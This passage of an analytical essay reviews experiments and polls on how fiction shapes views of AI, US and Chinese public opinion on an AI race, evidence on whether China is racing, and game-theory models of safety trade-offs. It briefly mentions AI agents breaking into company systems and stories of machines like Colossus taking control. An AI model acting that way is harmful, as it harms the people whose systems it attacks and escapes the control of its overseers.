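The most substantial experiments on fiction and political attitudes used stories without robots or AI. Jones and Paris (2018) report three of them in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, with about 970 participants in total. Participants in the first were adults, typically in their early thirties, and those in the other two were students. Some read passages and watched clips from *The Hunger Games*, in which teenagers rise up against a government that makes children kill one another on television. In the first experiment, others got *Divergent*, a similar series. A control group answered the questions without reading or watching anything.

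Jones and Paris asked how far various actions are justified if people perceive a government as unjust. Participants answered on a slider from 0, meaning never, to 100, meaning always. The averages across the three experiments were:

| Action | Control group | After *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Damaging property | 28 | 34 |
| Cyberattacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
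| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

The experimenters chose at random who saw the material, so the differences in the last four rows are probably effects of the story. They are small, and the average participant remained much closer to "never" than to "always". Jones and Paris tested only for increases here (one-tailed tests), which makes it easier to call a result significant. *Divergent* had similar effects on violent protest and armed rebellion, but no reliable effect on the other actions.

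The result for cyberattacks is the least consistent. Acceptance rose by nine points in the first experiment, six in the second and not at all in the third. The question was also about people attacking their own unjust government, so it has little bearing on cyberwar between states.

The third experiment included a group that read and watched news about real protests in Thailand. Students who had seen *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest seven points higher than this group did. The fiction seems to have affected students' views more than the news did, perhaps because *The Hunger Games* has a heroine and the news mostly shows crowds. However, the comparison involves fewer than 160 students.

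The stories changed opinions about the kinds of actions their heroes take, but did not reduce trust in politicians, even though both series are about wicked rulers. If AI stories work the same way, researchers should ask people about specific actions, such as destroying a machine against orders or bombing a rival's laboratory. A general question about whether AI is good or bad might miss the effect.

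People who already knew *The Hunger Games* were also more willing to accept violence, by about eight points, whether or not they saw the clips. This difference is similar to the effect of the clips, but it is only a correlation, because these people had chosen to read or watch the series. The clips didn't have a noticeably larger effect on them than on newcomers, whereas in Young and Carpenter's survey only fans reacted. This may be because newcomers can pick up a story from a clip but not from a list of titles.

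None of these measurements is of behaviour, and moving a slider seven points towards armed rebellion is very different from joining one. Hudson points out that after decades of research, psychologists still disagree about whether watching violence makes people violent.

### A jewel thief and his robot

Appel and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two full films. They recruited 65 and kept 56, after excluding those who missed the second survey or already knew one of the films. Of the 56, 29 watched *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. All answered questions right after the film and again about 16 days later.

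The robot film gave its viewers a clearer idea of how a robot could help elderly people. On a five-point scale of clarity, they scored one point higher than the other group, and 0.97 points higher in the second survey. But they were not significantly more willing to use such a robot or provide one for a relative. The gap was 0.16 points, and with so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a third of a point against robots to about two-thirds of a point in their favour.

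The paper still concludes that science fiction indirectly leads to greater acceptance of new technology. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robot, those with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted better with their own principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Only the first link was tested by assigning films at random. The others are correlations between the students' answers, and a student who already liked robots would probably have answered both sets of questions favourably. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea may also put some people off, which would explain why the film made no overall difference.

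The experiment gives only partial support to the theories of how stories persuade. The effect of *Robot and Frank* on understanding lasted but didn't grow. The two groups found their films equally absorbing, and the most absorbed viewers of *Robot and Frank* did not respond more strongly than the rest, though 29 people are too few to rule out a difference.

Frank's robot is kind to him, and Appel and colleagues accept that a film about the dangers of human pride might have had a more negative effect. People could presumably learn just as clearly from *Colossus* what a military computer is for, and become less willing to have one. They could also learn something false, such as that the computer is safe until it awakens. The questionnaire measured only whether people felt they understood, not whether their understanding was accurate.

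### What fans think, and how people talk

Surveys reach many more people than these experiments but show only correlations. Brewer and colleagues found in 2022 that people who consume more science fiction tend to support AI more. Nader and colleagues also linked viewing to attitudes to AI that year. In Young and Carpenter's sample, however, the heaviest viewers opposed autonomous weapons more than others did. These findings are compatible, since someone can support AI in general and still object to weapons that choose whom to kill.

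In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults how much they supported uploading human minds to computers, as in *Pantheon*, and making other planets habitable. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, income, politics and total time spent watching television and films. On a scale from 0 to 4, someone who watched science fiction nearly every day rated their support for mind uploading almost a point higher than someone who hardly ever watched it.

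*Pantheon* is grim about uploading, yet the audience for such fiction is unusually keen on it. The stories may not be the reason, because people who followed science and technology news were also more supportive, and that link was at least as strong. The survey may mostly have picked up a general interest in technology. Viewers who felt more immersed in science fiction also tended to think both technologies likelier, which fits the theory of absorption. But the researchers asked everything in one survey, so enthusiasm for the technology could have come before the immersion.

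Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, examined how people use these stories when they talk. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest who were not studying science or engineering, half in 2021 and 2022 and half in 2024 and 2025. The students described the worst and best futures with AI and robots they could imagine, however unlikely, and separately said what they expected.

Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. About a third used a title as shorthand, including one who described the bad future she imagined as "Like the Matrix!" Another student said *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it. If he is typical, a survey that counts only the films people have watched will miss part of their exposure.

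Few of the students took the films literally. Two considered science fiction highly realistic and six entirely unrealistic, while most thought it exaggerated real problems. They tended to expect anything like the films to be a century or two away. A few disliked the gloom so much that they had become more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film, as the disarmament groups had feared.

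The students found good futures harder to describe. They talked about robot vacuum cleaners and smart homes, and could think of very few hopeful films. Vicsek and Pinter call this contrast the "AI futures imagination gap" and argue that people who can't picture a better society will find it harder to work towards one. The interviews show the gap but not this effect, because nobody followed the students to see what they did. The interviews also don't show that films caused the gap. Disaster may be easier to describe than contentment, which would also explain why screenwriters prefer it. Lifland's team had similar difficulty writing a better ending for *AI 2027*.

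The bad futures that Vicsek and Pinter list include uprisings, machine dictatorship and people becoming useless, but not a race between governments. These students evidently remembered the war against the machines better than why the machines were built.

By the second set of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or similar programs, and they relied less on films to imagine what AI might become. Some of the students thought that using AI had exposed the films' exaggerations, and others thought it had made the films more believable. Young and Carpenter's survey and the experiments with *The Hunger Games* both date from before such programs were widely available. A film about AI may well have a different effect on viewers who already use them, though it isn't obvious whether the effect would be weaker.

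### A US-China crisis in one paragraph

The closest thing to an experiment on an AI race story is a pilot with 42 people. Its author recruited them from the chat channel of an online forum where AI risk is a frequent topic. About half of them, chosen at random, read a short scenario, and the others got no scenario. The reader plays the president of the United States, who learns that a Chinese AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. China intends to give the AI control of its systems, including its military, within days or weeks. The president's security team unanimously recommends an immediate strike, and the reader must decide whether to authorise it.

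Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next hundred years. Those who had read about the crisis gave higher estimates for all four. The average rose from 39 to 48 per cent for an agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons, from 23 to 28 per cent for inspections of each other's laboratories and data centres, from 13 to 19 per cent for a robust joint pause in AI development, and from 13 to 20 per cent for moving most AI research into a jointly monitored project.

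The direction is surprising, because a story about a secretive and dangerous China might be expected to make cooperation look less likely. But the pilot is much too small to settle the question. If individual estimates typically lay about 25 points from the average, two groups of 21 would often differ by seven or eight points by chance. The same people answered all four questions, so a few optimists in one group could have raised all four of its averages. The author reports a combined p-value of 0.040, meaning chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about once in 25 attempts, assuming the test accounted for each person's answers being related.

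The participants were also unusually well informed about AI, and the crisis was a role-playing exercise with no characters and hardly any plot. The participants estimated how likely cooperation was rather than saying whether they wanted it. Someone might think a treaty more likely after reading the scenario because it gave them the idea that governments would sign one after a disaster.

About eight of the people who read the scenario (38 per cent) authorised the strike. The other group didn't get this question, so the figure can't show that the scenario made anybody more warlike. A larger study should ask both groups about attacks as well as treaties, since the same story could make people more willing to support either.

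Judging from the studies of robots and dystopias, a good film about an AI race would probably give viewers a clearer picture of such a race and might change a few specific attitudes by several points, at least for a while. The direction of the change is harder to guess, because a viewer of *Colossus* could decide that neither country should build the machine, while a reader of *AI 2027* could decide that America should build it first and guard it better.

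An experiment could show which lesson people take away. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the "slowdown" ending, a plain summary of the argument or an unrelated story, then question them the same day and again a month later. They would need nearly 1,600 people in each group, compared with about 21 in the pilot, to have a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point change in the answers to a yes-or-no question. They would also have to keep questioning people who stopped reading halfway, because those who finish a long story about AI probably differ from those who don't.

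## What does the public think of an AI race?

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but most also want safety rules, even if those rules slow AI down. Polls have found both for years, so supporters and opponents of racing can each cite findings in their favor. Most of the polling is American, though two recent studies also surveyed people in China.

### Who should lead, and who does

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in June. Forty-three per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34 per cent said it was somewhat important, and 22 per cent said it was not too important or not important at all. Fifty-four per cent of Republicans chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. People aged 65 and over were more than twice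 as likely as those under 30 to do so.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) is more emphatic. In its survey of 2,000 Americans that spring, 37 per cent gave American leadership a 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 72 per cent gave it at least a 6. RAND asks whether the public regards AI as a contest the country must win, and answers with "a resounding yes". But 6 is only one step above the middle of the scale, so choosing it hardly amounts to demanding victory. Adding Pew's "somewhat important" to the top two answers gives 77 per cent, so the two surveys may have found similar opinions but used different cutoffs.

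RAND also found that people who were more familiar with AI cared more about the United States leading in AI but were no more worried about China leading. RAND interprets this to mean that people want the United States to lead largely because of the opportunities AI offers, while their worry about China comes from a wider rivalry. If so, people can want the United States to lead without wanting an AI arms race.

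More Americans also think their country is behind China in AI than think it is ahead. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent said China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12 per cent said the United States was, while 18 per cent thought the two were about equal and 33 per cent were not sure. The 36 per cent are probably wrong about the best models, since the *AI 2027* team found in its own check that China's were several months behind in mid-2026. Governments in the stories are just as ready to assume the other side is ahead.

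The belief is not very firm, though. Napolitan News Service (2026) reported in May that voters were almost evenly split on who led the world in AI research and development, with 33 per cent choosing China and 32 per cent the United States. The polls differ in wording and sample, so it is hard to say what accounts for the gap between their results.

Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) cites a Gallup survey in which 15 per cent of Americans were confident that their country would have the most advanced AI in ten years. In 1965, nearly half thought the country was ahead of the Russians in space. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the AI question was about the next decade and the space question was about the present.

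### Rules or speed

Gallup ran that survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit group, and questioned 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons*. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

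If the same people answered both questions, at least 59 per cent (79 + 80 − 100) must have given both answers, so most people want both to win and to have rules.

Other pollsters mentioned China or the prize for coming first. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers a December 2025 poll of 1,001 voters. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* covers a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more caution.

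| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or go as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| TIME | Take a careful, controlled approach, or go as fast as possible to be first with extremely powerful AI | 75% of each party for care |
| Fox News | Develop AI carefully to manage the risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 |
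| Swartz | Stricter rules, even if the lead might go to China | Majority for rules |

Respondents choose caution every time, but the wording of the questions favors it. Few people will tell an interviewer that they oppose care or data security. The questions are also vague about the risks of caution. Gallup's respondents risked slower progress and Change Research's risked losing a lead, but the questions didn't spell out what losing it would mean, which in the stories is losing the war. Swartz's article would be the most useful of the four if it gave percentages, because readers could then see how far support for rules falls when the question mentions China.

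In an earlier Change Research survey, in March 2025, most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) polled 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026. Most said the United States must develop AI faster than China, but respondents generally wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. The country can do both only if China also slows down or is already moving more slowly.

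The most recent survey comes from late September, after a summer of news about AI agents breaking into computer systems. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of 2,140 adults thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. The poll also asked how important several goals should be for the government. About 8 in 10 rated keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. Slightly under half said the same of competing with China, the lowest share for any of the six goals listed in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Respondents could rate every goal highly, so the low score for competition is more informative than it would be if they had been forced to choose between goals.

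### Weapons, and what the other side is doing

Opinion changes most when the question is about weapons and the rival already has a project. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48 per cent of Gallup's respondents opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 per cent supported it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries developed such weapons first, 53 per cent supported developing them and 32 per cent opposed it. Strong support roughly doubled, to 25 per cent.

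Brookings, a Washington think tank, had found almost the same jump in 2018. Thirty per cent of adult internet users wanted AI developed for warfare, rising to 45 per cent if adversaries were already doing it. This was before ChatGPT, so the reaction does not depend on what people have since learned from using chatbots.

CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that 74 per cent of Americans wanted their government to work for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. They wanted this even though 60 to 64 per cent of the same respondents had found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including the argument that restraint could give enemies the upper hand.

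A person with consistent preferences could give all these answers, because the questions describe different situations. Suppose a voter would most like neither country to have autonomous weapons, would tolerate both having them, and dreads only the rival having them. She says no when Gallup asks about building them, yes when Gallup adds that other countries are building them first, and yes to a treaty that binds everyone. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because each side would hold back if it could be sure the other would too. A voter who most wanted America alone to have the weapons would support building them whatever other countries did.

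Support rose by 14 points in Gallup's figures, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 14 in every 100 were conditional supporters who changed their answer because of the rival. That minority is enough to turn a country that leans against the weapons into one with a majority for them. If people in the rival country reason the same way, voters face the same security dilemma as generals. Each government can win over its doubters by pointing to the other country, and both then build weapons that the doubters on each side would have preferred nobody to have.

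The wider contradiction between wanting to lead and wanting to regulate has a similar explanation. People can want their country to lead, want rules at home and want the rival held back, and they don't have to choose when a poll asks about each separately. These aims conflict only if the rules slow America down and nothing slows China. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63 per cent of voters wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, which suggests that many want to slow China too.

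### What an article about the arms race changed

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested whether reading about the race changes these preferences. They published the results in January 2019, and Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. All the participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. One group read nothing else. Each of the other three groups also read a short news article:

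- The first article urged heavy American investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The second warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

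On average, people in Zhang and Dafoe's survey weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. The two ratings were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). If the public were divided into hawks and doves, the correlation would have been strongly negative.

Only the article with Musk's warning had a measurable effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, but did not reliably increase support for cooperation. Its readers were also more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives. The Hawking article carried much the same warning but changed neither rating, which makes the Musk result look less reliable. With three articles and two statements, there were six chances of finding an effect. Even if no article had any effect, at least one of six independent tests would pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold about 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶).

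The experiment also lacked a group that hadn't read about the race, so it tested only the effects of three additions to the story. The article about staying ahead of China may have made no difference because the opening paragraph already contained most of its argument.

### China and other countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a choice experiment, which avoided some of the trouble with wording. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. The proposals varied at random in their aim (people's safety or technological innovation), who wrote the rules (governments or technology firms) and whether the rules were national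 or international. Because these features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could measure how much each affected people's choices.

People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56 per cent of the time and the others 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preference was about as strong for warfare as for the workplace. It was much weaker than Gallup's 80 to 9, probably because people were weighing three things at once and nobody asked them to give up safety rules altogether.

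Respondents in six of the countries clearly preferred safety. Those in China leaned the same way, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Respondents in five countries preferred international rules to national ones, while those in China preferred national rules and those in the United States had no clear preference. A treaty to slow the race would need both the Chinese and American governments, and their publics are the least attracted to international rules. But the proposals never mentioned a rival or a lead, so the experiment can't show how Chinese or American respondents would choose if they thought the other country was ahead.

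*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. They mostly accepted the uses in which AI killed nobody or only advised people. The automatic defence system was the least popular in every country, though its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom.

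People who saw AI as risky were slightly more supportive of its military use, though Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to oppose it. They tentatively suggest that some respondents reason as in a security dilemma, fearing AI and therefore not wanting to be without it. Two of their other results make this less convincing. People with little confidence in the international order were less supportive of military AI, although fear of a dangerous world should have made them more supportive. Trust in China also had no clear connection with support in any country, including Taiwan and the United States, though distrust of Russia was associated with support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland. Jungherr and colleagues also suggest that people who see large risks in AI just think it is important, a simpler explanation that seems at least as likely.

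### How the answers compare with the plots

Americans accept most of the story's opening. In Gallup's survey, 85 per cent agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way, and 87 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years. Many also accept something like the awakening, since most people in the CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

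The public rejects rushing to build powerful AI, and seems doubtful about building it at all. In an AI Policy Institute poll that came close to asking about a decisive strategic advantage, only 23 per cent wanted the United States to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain such an advantage over Beijing, while 50 per cent wanted it to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful system. In an earlier poll for the institute, which Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported in 2023, 63 per cent said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. The institute is a campaigning organisation and chose the questions in both polls, but Gallup's results are consistent with them. Gallup found that 42 per cent wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies, 19 per cent with a few close ones, and 14 per cent alone.

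People also object to handing command to machines. Rocco reports in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* that 75 per cent of respondents to an advocacy group's poll agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement. On this evidence, few American voters would welcome a machine like Colossus as readily as the President does in Jones's novel.

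None of these polls included a question about whether one machine could defeat a nuclear power within hours. People who believed it could might be much more willing than these respondents to give up safety rules, just as thinking about a rival's weapons changed minds in Gallup's survey.

Poll answers can match a plot without being caused by it. The link Young and Carpenter found between heavy viewing and opposition to autonomous weapons did not show causation either. Presidents of both parties have spoken of the need to stay ahead of China in AI, and AI agents broke into a company's systems in July 2026. Either could lead people who have never seen the films to give the same answers. Writers also follow the news, so public worries may also influence the plots.

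Two people who discussed the September poll with the Associated Press show how hard it is to tell whether fiction shapes people's views of AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator*, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, objected to the argument that "they're doing it, so we have to do it". Nearly every machine in these stories is built for that reason, but the report of her interview mentions no film.

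## Does the race story describe the rivalry or help to cause it?

"They're doing it, so we have to do it" is a good argument only if they really are doing it. China and the United States certainly compete in AI, but people who argue about "the race" often mean different races. The two countries could be competing for customers, for better weapons or for the first superintelligence. The novels and films are mostly about superintelligence, while most of the evidence about China concerns customers and weapons.

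### The case for a real race

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually recognize its importance, so it did not reassure him that Beijing was not yet racing.

His most interesting point is that a large lead can make AI safer. If two countries are level, neither can stop to check its machine without falling behind. A country that is well ahead can use part of its lead for safety work, then negotiate worldwide rules from a position of strength. On this view, people who fear losing control of AI should want one country to be far ahead.

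Rendall and colleagues object that the plan depends on China letting the United States finish without attacking, and on Washington then using its lead to work on safety, which they say the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing. An American monopoly could also help a dictator inside the United States. These are serious objections to the plan, but they don't refute the claim that a close race is the most dangerous kind.

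In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, gave lawmakers a blunter version. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. The comparison also suggests that such a program can continue after the fear behind it proves unfounded, though the commission probably didn't intend that point. Many scientists joined the real Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would get the atomic bomb first. The project continued even after American investigators found in late 1944 that the Germans were nowhere near having one.

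In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which it opened by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The administration promised to remove regulations, speed up the construction of data centres, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI for the government, especially the military. In September 2026, when asked about calls for restraint, Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

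There is also evidence of Chinese ambition. In 2017 China's government announced a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Abiri (2025) collects later statements in the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in 2018 that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. At another session in April 2025, he called for mastering high-end chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers.

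China's military wants the technology as well. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the commission's latest report describes the People's Liberation Army trying to get Nvidia's most advanced chips despite American export controls. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the army hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) accused China of deliberately spreading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to make other countries dependent on them.

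The two countries' best models are also close in quality. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned Global Times, cites a Stanford report that put the leading American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. The figure comes from ratings in which users choose the better of two answers, so it measures how much people like a chatbot more than what a model could do in a war.

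Someone who believes in the race can therefore set aside what China's leaders want today, because the country is close enough that it could start racing within months if they changed their minds. Chesney similarly chose Germany as his invader because it was able to invade.

### The case that only one side is racing

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. It could create an us-against-them atmosphere in which people stop discussing risks openly and governments stop cooperating. An actual race would also tempt competitors to cut corners on safety, and a victory would leave the winner with too much power.

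Ó hÉigeartaigh later made a stronger claim in his essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction". The title refers to the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The strategy aims to bring AI into ordinary industries, help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. State planners compare AI to steam engines and electricity, which many countries can use at once, rather than to a weapon that benefits only its first owner.

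The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. Transformer answers that these companies spend far less than American ones. One of them, Zhipu, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison is a little unfair, because Alibaba is much richer than Zhipu.

Published plans are also weak evidence about secret projects. In Jones's novel, an American reading Soviet newspapers would have learned nothing about Guardian. But Transformer also reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need to do. This is better evidence, since large data centres are hard to hide.

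In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and they doubt that Washington has raced consistently either, because it let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. That last point has weakened, because in mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened its controls and moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China could still buy the H200 with a licence but was ordering few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

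Even if China isn't racing to superintelligence, many people in Washington think it is, and Transformer puts much of the responsibility on companies. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that privacy rules could put American firms behind Chinese ones. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had military contracts, took out a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". OpenAI's advice on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules for training AI.

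Companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China so that America stays ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Robert Work and Emanuel Prodan likewise drew opposite lessons from *The Terminator*. Citing the race, like citing the film, makes a proposal sound urgent without showing that it would work.

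Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essay. According to Transformer, it now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in chips, energy and data centres. This financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but people can also profit from true claims.

The critics also agree partly because they share authors and sources. The Transformer article is based on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's own editor, and Rendall and colleagues rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh for their main statement about who promotes the story. Their evidence about Chinese policy is still good, but they should not count as three independent sources.

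The United States and China are probably in an arms race over ordinary military AI, because both armies want faster weapons and each government warns about falling behind the other. A race to superintelligence is much more doubtful. American officials and companies have openly called for one, but there is little public evidence that China has joined.

### How a belief can start a race

In *Dr. Strangelove*, a newspaper report helps persuade the Soviets to build their doomsday device. The film plays this as a joke, but a false report could start a race between two governments that would both prefer not to race.

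Suppose each government can race or hold back, and values the results like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **We race** | 3 | 2 |

The best result for both is that neither races. The worst is to hold back alone. This is the assurance problem that poll answers about autonomous weapons suggested, and each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If *p* is the chance that the rival races, the average results are:

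- Holding back: 4(1 − *p*)
- Racing: 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, which is 3 − *p*

Holding back is the better choice only if *p* is below one third. A government that puts *p* at 20 per cent expects 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. If a persuasive story raises its estimate to 40 per cent, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races. The rival may not have planned to race, but once it sees the first government racing, it does better to race too and get 2 instead of 0. Both end up with half of what they would have had if both had held back, and the first government will probably conclude that it was right about its rival.

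Stories can also change how much a government values each result. In Franklin's superweapon tradition, the country that builds the weapon alone rules the world. If a government believes that and values racing alone at 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and reassurance won't help. *Colossus* can have the opposite effect. If a government decides that a race would end with a machine ruling both countries, and so values both racing at 0 instead of 2, holding back is never the worse choice.

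But some officials might find defeat worse than a shared catastrophe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that leaders in an AI race would think the same way. If such an official values holding back while the rival races at −1, and both racing still at 0, holding back is the better choice only when the chance that the rival races is below one half. So even *Colossus* would not persuade every president to hold back.

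Real governments don't fill in tables, and they can take many steps between racing and holding back, but there are signs of the same process in what looks like a security dilemma between the US and China. In October 2022, partly out of concern about AGI, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. China has since tried harder to make its own, which Bessent thinks is why it orders so few H200s.

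The American race story can't have created China's ambitions, though, since Xi spoke of the high ground four years before the chip controls. Transformer itself traces American fears to China's 2017 plan, and each country was reacting to the other.

There is also direct evidence, though only a single remark, that race talk affects the Chinese debate. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Nobody has shown that any Chinese rule changed because of that line.

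### How much safety would a racer give up?

A government that decides to race still has to choose how careful to be. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of that choice in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016).

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability plus the safety it gives up:

score = *c* + (1 − *s*)

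The team with the highest score builds the machine. The winner's safety level is the chance that the machine does no harm, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, losing to a safe winner is as good as winning, and at an enmity of 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

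Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7, team B has 0.5, and both know these figures. If both are completely safe, A wins by 0.2. B can overtake A by giving up slightly more than 0.2 of its safety, and A can respond by giving up some of its own. If enmity is 1, this continues until B has no safety left and a score of 1.5. A can match that score with a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and A wins because the model gives ties to the more capable team.

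If B minds losing less, it stops sooner. A can keep a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

| Enmity | Safety A can keep | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |

This partly supports Aschenbrenner. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.5 instead of 0.2 would cut the chance of disaster from 80 to 50 per cent. But he seeks support for a bigger lead by arguing that the free world's survival is at stake, and that argument also raises the enmity. If a country doubles its lead but also convinces both sides that losing would be twice as bad, it is no safer than before.

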